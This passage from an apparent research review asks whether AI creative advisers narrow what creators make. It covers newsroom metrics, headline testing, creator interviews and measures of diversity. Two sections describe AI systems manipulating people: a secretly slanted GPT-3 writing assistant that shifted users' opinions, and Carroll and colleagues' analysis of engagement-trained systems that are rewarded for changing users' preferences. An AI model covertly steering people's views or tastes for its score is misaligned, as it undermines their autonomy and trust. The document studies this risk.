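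An ordinary AI model can cause that repetition without any data on engagement. Hu and colleagues (2026), who studied ten fiction authors, say that current AI writing tools lack timely feedback from audiences. The rewriting that Zhang describes is closer to engagement advice, because the person chooses a novel to imitate based on its success.

Novelists also differ in how much help they will accept. A survey of amateur authors on Wattpad, cited in *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026), found that most were open to using AI for editing or brainstorming. But the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 97% of the British novelists surveyed were extremely negative about AI writing whole novels, and that those who valued AI did so mainly for routine tasks. An adviser that suggests plots would probably find more users on Wattpad than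 among established British novelists.

Chinese authors respond quickly when a platform changes what it promotes. On August 18, 2026, Qidian penalized a group of novels that it judged to contain too much AI writing, including dozens from its front-page rankings. The authors could still publish, but their books lost their rankings and recommendations. One author told China Newsweek that revising to meet Qidian's requirements left them exhausted every day.

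### Similar figures, different newsrooms

Journalists have had detailed audience figures for longer than most creators, and researchers have spent months observing how they use them. For *News at Work* (2010), the sociologist Pablo Boczkowski studied newspapers in Buenos Aires and measured how similar their coverage was. He found that the hard news on competing front pages overlapped more after the papers' websites began publishing throughout the day.

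The similarity came more from journalists watching one another than from journalists watching their audience. Hard-news staff at *Clarín*'s website constantly monitored rival sites and matched what they found. Feature writers there worked more slowly and took much less notice of rivals. Readers told Boczkowski that they disliked getting the same news everywhere but felt unable to change it. Newsrooms can therefore produce increasingly similar work that their readers don't want, even without an AI adviser.

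Journalists can also ignore what the audience prefers. For *The News Gap* (2013), Boczkowski and Eugenia Mitchelstein compared the stories that news sites displayed most prominently with the ones readers clicked on most. Editors favored politics, economics and international affairs more than readers did. The gap narrowed during elections and political crises, when readers became more interested in public affairs.

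Angèle Christin's *Metrics at Work* (2020) provides the strongest evidence that metrics don't determine how people behave. Christin did fieldwork at two news websites, one in New York and one in Paris, that used the same analytics software, Chartbeat. In New York, editors followed the traffic closely, but writers mostly left that to them and cared more about what other journalists thought. In Paris, editors were more critical of chasing clicks, yet writers checked their traffic figures anxiously and saw them as a sign of whether their work mattered to the public.

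Christin attributes the difference to the two countries' histories of journalism. American newsrooms had long separated commercial judgments from writers' work, whereas French journalists were more used to thinking of their readers as a public to engage. She compared only two sites, so other explanations are possible, such as the editors' personalities. But the contrast does show that a dashboard doesn't have one predictable effect.

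Caitlin Petre found a similar contrast within New York. *All the News That's Fit to Click* (2021) draws on research at Chartbeat, *The New York Times* and the blog company Gawker Media. Gawker displayed traffic rankings in the office and tied bonuses to audience size, and its writers said they checked the figures compulsively. At the *Times*, managers limited who could see the data, and editors often used it to support decisions they already wanted to make.

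Petre also describes how Chartbeat tried to win over journalists by making its product enjoyable to use and deferring to their news judgment. Chartbeat had to please newsrooms to keep them as customers, and Ask Studio's ratings similarly reward answers that please creators.

Some journalists pursued traffic without letting it determine all their work. In early 2012 Gawker's editor, A. J. Daulerio, assigned one writer each day to post whatever would bring in traffic, so that the others could spend their time on more ambitious work. The traffic posts were probably similar to those on other sites, but they supported more distinctive work. A creator could similarly use an AI adviser to make one formulaic video a week that supports an unusual one.

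### What headline tests reward

Many news sites show different visitors different headlines for the same story and keep the one that gets the most clicks. These tests resemble YouTube's title and thumbnail tests. Researchers know most about those run by Upworthy, which became famous in the early 2010s for emotional headlines and later let academics study more than 32,000 of its tests.

In *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analyzed Upworthy's headline tests and found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. In *Reading Dies in Complexity* (2024), Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers analyzed tests from Upworthy and *The Washington Post* and found that simpler headlines got more clicks. In a follow-up experiment, ordinary readers paid more attention to simpler headlines, but professional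 journalists did not.

Journalists therefore seem unlikely to converge on simple headlines by following their own taste, but testing would push them that way. If audiences of different sites respond alike, the sites will move in the same direction even without sharing data.

But small effects are hard to detect in a single test. If 1.5% of visitors click on a headline, a change that improves the rate by 2.3% would bring it to about 1.53%, and a test would need roughly two million visitors per version to detect the difference reliably. Most newsrooms have far fewer, so luck will partly decide the winner unless one headline is much better than another. This luck preserves some variety, as arbitrary choices did in the laboratory picture markets.

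A platform that combined millions of tests could detect such small effects, and its adviser could then recommend slightly more negative words to every creator. Each gain would be tiny, but the advice would push headlines in the same direction.

Neither of these studies compared different sites' headlines before and after they adopted testing, so they show what kinds of headlines win tests, not whether headlines became more alike. Other sites copied Upworthy's style, and in August 2014 Facebook announced that it would show fewer links with "clickbait" headlines, so publishers had to adapt to Facebook's rules as well as to what readers clicked.

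### Scripts based on viewing data

Raustiala and Sprigman place film and television companies on a scale of how much they use data in the creative process, from recommending finished works, to choosing what to fund, to specifying what goes into a work.

As of 2019, Netflix used viewing data to choose shows but did not appear to do much to shape their details after approving them. Its records suggested that people who liked the original British *House of Cards* also liked films directed by David Fincher or starring Kevin Spacey. Netflix committed $100 million to two seasons of an American version with both of them, without making a pilot. Amazon made pilots and collected about 20 pages of data on how viewers responded to each.

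MindGeek (now Aylo), the owner of Pornhub, ran some of the world's most popular pornography sites and produced more than 400 films a month, typically for $5,000 to $8,000 each. It worked with regular producers and used viewing data to write scripts and specify details of the shoots.

Raustiala and Sprigman saw one of these scripts, a parody of a successful Hollywood film. It allowed some improvised dialogue but usually fixed the performers' movements and positions in advance. It also stated who should keep their clothes on, because viewing data showed that this was essential to the genre. MindGeek told them that its analysis had shown which dialogue, acts and camera angles attracted the most viewers, and that other scripts specified furniture and carpets.

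The data was unusually useful because visitors to Pornhub often switched between several videos in an average visit of about ten minutes, which supplied many comparisons per visit. The films were also cheap and quick to make, so MindGeek could act on a trend before it passed.

MindGeek is the clearest documented case of creative advice backed by control of distribution. A YouTuber can ignore a suggestion in the Inspiration tab, but a producer commissioned by MindGeek was working for the company that wrote the script, paid for the film and ran the sites where people would watch it.

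Even so, MindGeek's own films may have had little direct effect on the range of available videos. At 400 films a month, it made about 4,800 a year, while people uploaded about five million videos to Pornhub in 2018, so its films would amount to about one in a thousand. They could matter much more if the sites promoted them heavily or other producers copied them, but Raustiala and Sprigman did not measure either.

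The data may also have led to films on new subjects. MindGeek tracked sudden changes in searches and commissioned films to meet the demand. In 2018 the searches that grew most on Pornhub included "romantic" and "tattooed women". A company that follows searches this closely could cover more subjects while filming them all in the same few ways.

Much of the account comes from the company. Raustiala and Sprigman interviewed its chief executive twice by phone and spoke to its communications staff, who had reason to present it as technically advanced. They also talked to competitors and others in the industry. They don't compare films based on data with other films, so it is unclear whether the detailed instructions attracted more viewers.

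*Libido for Dystopia*, a post on the blog Illusion of More, objects that pornography differs too much from almost all other creative work to be a model for it. The objection is good for novels and television dramas, which take longer to make and give a company fewer data points per viewer, but weaker for short online videos, which, like pornography, are cheap, quick to make and easy to abandon for the next one.

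### What YouTube's dashboard shows

YouTubers get much of their information from YouTube Studio, whose dashboard figures can guide them even without a chatbot's interpretation. *Knowing the audience on digital platforms* (Teurlings, 2023) examines which figures appear there. The dashboard shows creators a few facts about who their viewers are, such as age, gender and location, and many more about what they do, such as whether they return, what else they watch and when they stop watching.

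The dashboard largely leaves out how viewers experienced the video. If half the audience of a bicycle repair video leaves at the fourth minute, they may have been bored, or they may have learned how to fix the brake and gone to do it. The graph is the same in both cases, and a creator who wants to keep people watching might move the useful part to the end.

Teurlings argues that the dashboard's choice of figures steers creators toward larger audiences and longer viewing. The help text for one report, on other videos that a channel's audience watched, also advised creators to use it to find topics, titles and thumbnail ideas. Teurlings analyzed the dashboard but did not interview its users, so the analysis shows what the dashboard encourages, not whether creators comply.

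The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre's *New research suggests regulation could actually enhance user-creativity* summarizes work by Xiaoren Wang of the University of Glasgow, who identified psychological and economic features of video platforms that could discourage creativity. One is uncertainty about which videos will succeed, which makes it safest to make something like a video that already has. The recommender may add to this pressure toward similar videos because it relies on past viewing.

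Wang bases the argument on earlier research, not on interviews with YouTubers. Wang suggests that rewards such as money can reduce creativity, but Kerkhof found that YouTube videos became more distinctive when creators could include more advertising.

### How YouTubers respond

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Creator-friendly Algorithms*, interviewed 14 South Korean YouTubers for up to two hours each, asking them to open YouTube Studio and talk through past decisions. Half made videos full time, and the group's channels covered subjects from computer science to beauty and games.

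The creators talked about being "blessed" by the algorithm when a video suddenly took off and "doomed" when their work failed. Most wanted to repeat a success. Some updated the title and thumbnail of the successful video, made a series of similar videos, or tried to work out which features had mattered and use them again. Many also chose timely subjects because they thought the algorithm would favor them.

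This is the behavior one would expect from the popularity experiments, but the creators were often wrong about what worked. One vlogger thought the algorithm would reward a light subject, an entertaining title and a thumbnail with the vlogger's own face, but an eating video made to test the idea did not get the views the vlogger hoped for. An animator made videos that were similar to each other, and one passed a million views while another did poorly.

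The interviews also show how creators come to avoid certain subjects. One creator stopped making videos on less popular diversity themes, such as LGBTQ subjects, because advertisers might not like them. A gaming YouTuber wanted to start a channel on something other than *Minecraft*, whose popularity was fading, but hesitated because it was unclear what the algorithm would pick. Both decisions reduced variety, and someone studying only published videos would not see either.

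Other creators chose not to follow trends. The maker of a music playlist channel avoided trendy songs to focus on personal expression. A beauty YouTuber decided against popular subjects for fear of losing the channel's identity. Another creator had stopped worrying about views because companies noticed the quality of the videos and paid for sponsored work. That income let the creator ignore the algorithm, just as traffic duty at Gawker freed other writers to work on more ambitious stories.

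Creators tended to start by trying to please the algorithm, then turn against it after repeated failures. An adviser whose predictions were better than their own guesses might therefore keep them following the data for longer.

In four workshops, 12 creators then proposed improvements to YouTube. They wanted some control over the algorithm, better ways of judging videos, and creative inspiration and guidance. So some of the people who complained most about the algorithm would apparently welcome an adviser.

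Interviews like these can show what creators do and why, but not how many do it. If 20% of creators followed some practice, 14 randomly chosen interviews would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If 5% did, the chance would be only about 51%. The 14 were also not a random sample. Choi and colleagues chose people who said that the algorithm had affected their creative process, and the workshop accepted only people who described a complaint about it, so both would miss creators who never think about the algorithm.

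Self-reports are also limited because creators can't see why YouTube promoted a video. When they say that the algorithm prefers entertaining videos to educational ones, they are reporting a belief. Their accounts of how they acted on it are more reliable, though they may exaggerate their independence or forget how often they copied a hit. Even a false belief matters for studying variety, because a creator who drops educational videos in response to it changes the catalogue in the same way as one who drops them because YouTube really does show them to fewer people.

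## Whether audiences come to want what they are given

The last step of the argument, that people who see mostly similar work start to want similar work, is the least tested. YouTubers can describe what they changed to suit the algorithm, but they can't say whether their viewers came to like the result. Nobody seems to have given some people a narrow catalogue and others a varied one for months, then let both groups choose freely. The closest evidence comes from experiments on what people click, download or write. Most of it suggests that a change in supply alters what audiences pick more easily than what they like.

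### Explanations that fit the same viewing figures

In the cooking example, an adviser recommends family stories and creators add them. If story-heavy videos' share of viewing then rises from 60% to 90%, there are at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happened | If plain recipes became easy to find |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers' tastes changed | After a year of stories, a plain recipe feels cold | Viewers would stay with stories |
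| The choice narrowed | Many viewers still prefer plain recipes but rarely see one | Those viewers would switch back at once |
| Viewers misjudge their own tastes | They have seen too few plain recipes to know they prefer them | They would switch after trying several |
| Creators' tastes changed | Working with the adviser taught creators to like stories | Viewers might switch, but few creators would want to make plain recipes |

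Only the first is a preference shift among viewers, though several of these could happen together.

The third explanation comes from *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026), which models a consumer whose tastes never change but who has to learn them from experience. Suppose a viewer gains 8 points of enjoyment from close-ups and loses 2 from family stories. If every video has both, each video is worth 6 points, and the viewer might credit 3 to each feature. A single recipe video with close-ups and no story would be worth 8 points instead of the expected 3, and the viewer could then work out that stories had been reducing their enjoyment.

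Della Lena and colleagues proved that consumers learn slowly when new experiences repeat the most common combinations of features, and faster when new experiences break up those combinations. An adviser that keeps recommending the usual combination could therefore sustain demand for a feature that viewers don't enjoy. Real viewers are unlikely to reason this precisely, but they may well blame or credit the wrong feature.

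### A loop that runs on fixed tastes

An AI adviser learns from how audiences respond to a catalogue that its own advice helped to shape. Viewing figures can therefore change a lot without any change in tastes.

Suppose 60% of viewers prefer stories and 40% prefer plain recipes, and these preferences never change. Each viewer sees four videos picked at random and watches one, choosing their preferred kind if it is among the four. The adviser recommends whichever kind got more views in total, and each year half of the remaining plain-recipe creators follow the advice.

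| Year | Plain recipes in the catalogue | Viewers who prefer stories | Viewing that goes to stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 59% |
| 2 | 25% | 60% | 72% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 60% | 83% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 60% | 91% |

By the fourth year, about three quarters of the people who want a plain recipe don't see one among their four videos, so anyone looking only at the last column would wrongly conclude that viewers were coming to prefer stories.

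Views per video would show that plain recipes are undersupplied. In the fourth year, the average plain recipe gets about 50% more views than the average story-heavy one, because so few plain recipes are left to share the demand. But this signal disappears when the last plain-recipe creator switches, because there are then no new plain recipes to measure, as with beekeeping in the earlier example.

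Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found a similar loop in a field experiment on a short-video platform's recommender. To encourage people to go to bed, the platform had celebrities record brief videos urging viewers to rest, and between 1 and 5 a.m. it ranked these videos higher for a random group of users. Late-night use rose by 14.75% in that group and overall use by 2.18%. Engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

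Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it collected too little evidence to change its recommendations. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender then favored related videos on its own. The researchers support this with data on what the feeds contained and on users who had previously seen different amounts of celebrity content. Still, the data would look similar if the campaign had created the users' taste for that content instead of uncovering it.

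A recommender can break such a loop by promoting a neglected video for a few days. This is harder for an adviser, which must first persuade someone to make that kind of video.

### What a download count changes

The best-known evidence that audiences follow one another comes from Music Lab, an artificial music market described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers. Participants chose what to listen to from a list of 48 songs by unknown bands, rated each song they heard, and could then download it.

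Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, so they could observe the same market develop eight times.

In all eight worlds, success was spread less equally among songs than it was when people chose without seeing download counts. In the first experiment, which listed songs in random order, the average Gini coefficient was 0.35 with counts and 0.25 without. In the second, which put the most downloaded songs at the top, it was 0.51 with counts and 0.20 without. The most successful songs also differed more from world to world. The best songs, judged by how they did without counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

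In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalyzed the data, separating the decision to try a song from the decision to download it after listening. They concluded that the counts affected only the first, so these results may not show that popularity changes taste.

Suppose 40% of the people who try a certain song download it. If 100 people try it, it gets 40 downloads. If 300 people try it because they see a high download count, it gets 120. Downloads have tripled, although listeners like the song as much as before.

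Krumme and colleagues tested this idea with a simulation in which counts influenced only what people tried. For the second experiment, it produced a Gini coefficient of 0.52, close to the observed 0.51. This fit doesn't rule out a small effect on liking, but the results can be explained without one.

False popularity counts can also make songs popular. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, 12,207 people used the same kind of music market, and researchers showed some of them the popularity ranking upside down. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the inversion didn't hold for every song.

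Music Lab provides little evidence about tastes that form slowly through repeated exposure, because each person could take part only once. It does show that a work can become a hit because people saw that others had chosen it. In that case, an adviser that learns from hits would encourage creators to copy features that listeners had never particularly wanted.

### Audiences that don't follow the supply

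The mere exposure effect, people's tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, gives psychologists a reason to expect taste to follow supply over longer periods. Lin and colleagues likewise assume, in their model of how viewers and creators influence each other, that viewers drift toward what they already like. Field evidence on feeds gives less cause for concern.

Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, ran an experiment with 2,141,267 users of the Chinese app WeChat over two weeks in January 2022. One group got articles picked by an algorithm that aimed to raise clicks and other engagement. Two other groups got articles their friends had shared, one with the friends' names shown and one without. WeChat sorts articles under 60 topic tags, and the researchers counted an article as novel if the user hadn't clicked on any article with the same tag in the previous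 month.

The algorithm showed people about 1.3% fewer novel articles than their friends did. But among the articles people clicked, the share of novel ones was 2.82% higher with the algorithm than with friends' articles shown without names. Adding friends' names raised that share by only 0.68%. The algorithm seems to have been better at finding unfamiliar topics that a particular person would enjoy.

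Users in all groups still preferred familiar topics. The odds of clicking on an article were about half as high if its topic was new to the user, so someone who clicked on 10% of familiar articles would click on about 5% of unfamiliar ones. Repeated exposure could explain this preference, but users may also have clicked on the familiar topics in the first place because they already liked them.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a similar benefit at Netflix. In an experiment with more than 8.5 million subscribers, better recommendations raised overall engagement and shifted viewing toward moderately popular titles that suited each viewer better.

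These two experiments weaken the claim that optimizing for engagement must narrow what people consume. But both concern recommenders, not advisers. If advisers had made the articles more alike, WeChat's algorithm would have had fewer unexpected articles to recommend. Topic tags also wouldn't show if articles on 60 subjects all had the same opening. And two weeks of clicks can't show whether anyone's taste changed.

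*Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a longer test of whether viewers adapt when one kind of work becomes much more common. It covers the local business and services channel of a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. About 35% of the channel's active creators adopted the platform's AI video tool between June 2024 and May 2025, and AI videos made up about 30% of uploads.

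Viewers had not come to prefer AI videos by May 2025. One comparison used 47,288 pairs of views from that April and May, matched on the viewer's habits, the creator's record and the time of day. People were 7.6 percentage points less likely to watch an AI video than a human-made one for at least seven seconds, or to the end if it was shorter. They were also 2.7 points less likely to finish it. AI videos averaged 21 seconds, compared with 41 for those made by people, so they should have been easier to finish.

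The true gap may be wider, because the study counted any video without the platform's AI label as human-made, and an outside detector flagged 24% of a sample of unlabeled videos as AI-generated. But the study has no comparable measure from before the AI tool arrived, so viewers could have come to like AI videos more without yet liking them as much as human-made ones. Some of the researchers work for Kuaishou, a Chinese video company.

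The study shows how creators can flood a catalogue with work that audiences like less. In a comparison of 2,497 matched pairs, creators who used the AI tool typically published about four more videos over the two months than those who didn't, but got about as many total views. An adviser that ranked methods by total views per creator would have no basis for discouraging AI videos. The platform's recommender partly corrected for this by showing AI videos to fewer people, and it showed each new one less as their number grew. Shi and colleagues found no sign that viewers watched less of each video overall as AI uploads grew.

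### Writers who take on the tool's views

Creators work more closely with an adviser than audiences do, and the experiments found that this contact changed what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested text from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue one side.

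People who got suggestions from the model that favored social media were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical model were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help, and the model also influenced those who spent four to six minutes on the task, though about half as much as it influenced the fastest writers. This suggests that people weren't just accepting text to finish quickly.

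In a survey of their own opinions afterward, 35% of the participants who had written alone said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favorable model. The shifts in both directions were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but they came from one short task. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the model, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

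A follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two further experiments with 2,582 people. The assistant moved attitudes more than just reading the same suggestions did, so writing with them seems to matter. Warning people about the bias, before or after, didn't reduce the effect. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* puts the shift at almost half a point on a five-point scale and says it occurred even among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

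Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how AI suggestions influence writing by interviewing 19 people while replaying their writing sessions and by analyzing the records of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had finished thinking of their own ideas, and the writers then judged and built on those suggestions. Topics the model suggested were much more likely to appear in the essay, even in the parts people typed themselves. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

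The researchers measured opinions about social media, not taste in videos, and did so in the same short session as the writing, so the shifts may have faded. Their models also pushed one side far harder than an ordinary adviser would. But Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people without firm views may infer what they think from what they have just done, which could also happen in creative work. A new creator who has opened twenty videos with a family story because an adviser suggested it may decide that this is their style.

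If that happens, creators would become worse at checking the advice. Creators decide which suggestions to use, and YouTube draws on their ratings of Ask Studio's answers to improve its technology. Someone whose taste had moved toward the adviser's suggestions would accept more of them and rate them more highly, and YouTube would take this to mean the advice had improved.

### Systems scored on tastes they can change

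So far, any change in taste has been a side effect. But if a company trained an adviser to maximize engagement over a long period, training could reward changing audiences' tastes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out when this happens.

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that one fixed rule scores every outcome. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change. If θ₀ is the person's state of mind in the first round, θ₁ in the second and so on, a system that maximizes engagement is maximizing

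total score = R(θ₀, first round) + R(θ₁, second round) + R(θ₂, third round) + …

Here R is the score for what the system does in a round, judged by the preferences the person has in that round, which may have changed since earlier rounds.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob, who dislikes them. The first round scores −100, but it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and every later round scores 100. Over three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is better than leaving Bob alone. The system doesn't need to aim at changing people's minds, because changing them raises its score.

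The same can happen with recipes. Suppose a viewer who likes plain recipes watches ten minutes of them a week. If they get only family stories, they watch six minutes a week for 20 weeks, then acquire the taste and watch twelve. They watch 80 fewer minutes over the first 20 weeks and then two more minutes a week than they used to, so their total viewing catches up after 60 weeks. Training that counted six months of watch time would not reward changing this viewer's taste, but training that counted two years would.

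Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for cases with two possible states of mind and a change that can't be undone. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, making the change always scores higher over a long enough horizon.

A short horizon doesn't remove the problem. Clickbait gets a click now but loses viewers' trust later, so a system that counts only the next click will recommend it. YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommender partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon removes the incentive to disappoint viewers, but it can also reward the system for changing what they want.

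None of this is evidence that present advisers change what audiences want. YouTube, TikTok and Meta haven't said that they train an adviser on engagement. An adviser that only looks up past hits gains nothing from a change in taste. Changing viewers' tastes through an adviser is also slower than through a recommender, because creators have to make the videos first.

### Earlier tastes or later ones

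Suppose the viewer's taste really has changed, and they now enjoy twelve minutes of stories more than they ever enjoyed ten minutes of plain recipes. The adviser has then made cooking videos better by their present taste but worse by their earlier one.

Relying on people's earlier tastes seems to protect them from manipulation, but it also ties them to what they once wanted. Few adults would want software to keep serving the music they liked at twelve. Following an old preference can even make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that served this ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

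Judging by people's later tastes respects what they learn over time. The objection is that it approves any change, however it came about, as long as the person ends up satisfied. It would approve a feed that turned someone into a conspiracy theorist, if he was pleased with the feed afterward.

A third approach is to use what people would have wanted if the system had never existed as the standard. That is hard to establish for creative work, because creators were tailoring their work to sales charts and traffic figures long before AI advisers arrived. This standard also leaves no room for tastes to improve, though some people are glad that a teacher or a friend taught them to enjoy something difficult.

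The most cautious rule in the paper allows a system to act only if every version of the person would think the result at least as good as doing nothing. Under this rule, an adviser could suggest clearer sound, which fans of plain recipes and fans of stories both like, but couldn't push creators toward stories, because the viewer's earlier self would object. In many situations, including Bob's, the rule permits no action. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either rewarded unwelcome influence in some cases or was too cautious to be very useful.

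They also point out that we can't tell from the mathematics which changes are welcome. If the conspiracy theories in Bob's example were replaced with opera, the scores could stay the same, but many people would call the result an education. For entertainment, it seems reasonable to give more weight to a later taste if the viewer acquired it while other kinds of work were still easy to find. It is harder to say that a viewer chose family stories if they came to like them after a year in which nothing else was available.

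## How to detect an adviser's influence

To find out whether an adviser has made a catalogue less varied, a researcher needs to measure how varied the works are and estimate what creators would have made without the advice. Both are difficult, because different measures can give conflicting results for the same works, and creators who never use the adviser may copy those who do.

### Four measures of variety

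Most of the studies described so far use the average similarity between pairs of embeddings. Another common approach is to sort works into topics and calculate the effective number of topics,

e^(−Σ p ln p),

where *p* is each topic's share of the works. Three equally common topics score 3. The earlier market with 80 baking channels, 15 on bicycle repair and 5 on beekeeping scores only 1.8, because baking dominates it. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out that indices of this kind ignore how similar the categories are. Sourdough, baguettes and bicycle brakes count as three topics, just as sourdough, brakes and beekeeping do.

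*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduces a measure of diversity that doesn't need a list of topics. The researcher fills in a table of the similarity between every two works, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), and divides every entry by the number of works. The eigenvalues of the resulting table add up to 1, and each shows how much of the table one independent pattern accounts for. Using them in place of *p* in the formula above gives the Vendi score, which is 10 for ten completely different works and 1 for ten identical ones.

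A researcher can also measure how far each creator's new work is from their own past work, as the experiment with Reddit awards did.

The measures can give different results, as in this example adapted from Friedman and Dieng, who use shapes and colors. Two bread channels and two bicycle repair channels each make one video. In each pair, one video is fast and the other is slow. An adviser then finds that bread videos do better fast and bicycle repair videos do better slow, and all four channels follow its advice. Two videos get half a point of similarity for sharing a topic and half a point for sharing a pace.

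| Measure | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between pairs | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of topics | 2 | 2 |
| Vendi score | 2.83 | 2 |
| Average distance from own earlier video | | 0.25 |

The average similarity stays the same because the two videos on each topic are now identical, while the bread videos have become less similar to the bicycle videos. Measured by distance from past work, the creators look more adventurous. Only the Vendi score falls with the loss of the slow bread video and the fast bicycle video. Its eigenvalues were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 before the advice, and are 0.5 and 0.5 after it.

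Friedman and Dieng also show that average similarity becomes less sensitive as a collection becomes more varied. If a catalogue covers 100 unrelated topics equally, two random works differ in topic 99% of the time. If half the topics disappear, two random works still differ 98% of the time, but the Vendi score falls from 100 to 50. Finding no change in average similarity is therefore weak evidence that a large catalogue has kept its variety.

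*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 items. The collections differed in how many categories they contained, how evenly the items were spread among the categories, or how unrelated the categories were. A good measure should rank the collections correctly by diversity. The average distance between pairs did fairly well on artificial data, but its rank correlation with the correct order fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia. Several other measures did better, including the Vendi score and Graph Entropy, which first links the items into a network and was the best overall. None of the 21 responded to only one of the three kinds of difference.

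Su and colleagues advise against using the average distance. That seems too strict for research on advisers, because the adoption formula of Nguyen and colleagues relies on an average over pairs to predict diversity at different levels of use. The benchmark also tested only whether measures rank collections correctly, not whether the size of a change means anything to a reader or viewer. Reporting the average alongside the Vendi score takes little extra work.

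### False alarms

Longer texts can look more alike because they cover more. Suppose there are ten points a reviewer might make about a restaurant, and each reviewer picks some at random. If each picks three, two reviews share 0.9 points on average, or 30% of the points in each. If each picks six, they share 3.6 points, or 60%. Change.org petitions grew much longer when the AI tool arrived, so length may explain part of their increased similarity. Comparing only the first 100 words of every text is a simple way to check for this.

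Embeddings of very short texts may also be unstable or biased. For this reason, Jo and Raghavan left out stories of fewer than 200 words and camera pitches of fewer than 75 when they tracked how drafts developed. Video titles are far shorter, so a study of titles should have people check a sample of the results.

New creators can change a catalogue's Vendi score even if existing creators do nothing differently. Suppose the existing creators' work has a score of 8, and the newcomers' work is completely unlike it but has a score of only 2 by itself. Friedman and Dieng give a formula for calculating the score of the combined catalogue.

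| Newcomers' share of all works | Vendi score of the whole catalogue |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 |
| 25% | 9.9 |
| 50% | 8.0 |
| 75% | 5.0 |

The established creators' work does not change, but a researcher who compared the first and last rows would conclude that creators had converged. The adviser might have brought the newcomers in, but that is different from changing what people make. Researchers can distinguish the two effects by calculating the score separately for creators who were active throughout.

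The results also depend on the embedding. Su and colleagues repeated their test with three embedding models designed to capture meaning. With one model, the average distance was weak at detecting both the number of categories and how evenly items were spread among them. With another it was reasonable at both, and with the third it was good only at detecting evenness. With an embedding designed to capture style, the measures could not detect differences in subject. Advisers seem more likely to make openings, pacing and titles alike than to make subjects alike, so a researcher needs an embedding that represents those features, or a direct measure such as the number of seconds before the finished loaf appears in a baking video. Embedding a video's transcript would not be enough to measure pacing, because the transcript contains almost nothing about it.

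One protection is to choose several measures before seeing the data. Jo and Raghavan specified seven based on embeddings and four based on wording. In their story trial, AI's effect on the finished stories almost vanished on the wording measures but remained on the embedding measures. A researcher who used only a wording measure would have found almost no harm from AI.

Every text's similarity score depends on all the other texts in its group, so the scores are not independent and ordinary tests make the margin of error too small. Jo and Raghavan instead recalculated each result many times, leaving out a different participant each time, and used the variation to estimate the error. A study of a platform would have to leave out a whole channel at a time, because a channel's videos tend to resemble one another.

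### Trials that let creators copy one another

The most obvious design is a holdout, in which a platform gives most creators the adviser but withholds it from a random group for about a year. Because assignment is random, news events and fashions should affect both groups alike. The problem is that both groups publish on the same platform.

Suppose that after a year, advised creators' videos have become 0.05 more similar to one another. Unadvised creators have copied some of those videos, so their own have become 0.03 more similar. The trial's estimate of the adviser's effect is the difference, 0.02. That estimate misses 60% of the effect on advised creators and all of the effect on unadvised creators. If the copying continued until both groups reached 0.05, the estimate would be zero.

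The error can also go the other way. Some illustrators on Pixiv moved away from subjects that AI images had crowded. If unadvised creators reacted the same way and became 0.01 less similar, the trial's estimate would be 0.06.

A recommender can link the two groups even if creators never watch one another. Luo and colleagues note that in their experiment with celebrity bedtime videos, videos that became popular in the group that saw the campaign could also rise in the rankings for everyone else, which would make the measured difference too small. They thought the distortion was limited because the campaign changed only about 0.25% of the videos recommended to that group each day, but that reasoning would not apply to an adviser that a million creators use.

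### Comparing whole markets

A staggered launch avoids much of the copying by giving whole countries the adviser at different times, as happened with the Change.org tool. Outsiders can study such a launch without the platform's cooperation if they know who had access and when. Corpus and colleagues had to exclude 26 weeks when Change.org was testing its tool, because they couldn't tell which users had it. For YouTube's Ask Studio, the best opportunity may have passed, since everyone who uses the Studio app can now get it. YouTube's planned system for automatically replacing weak thumbnails would offer another opportunity if it launched in some countries first.

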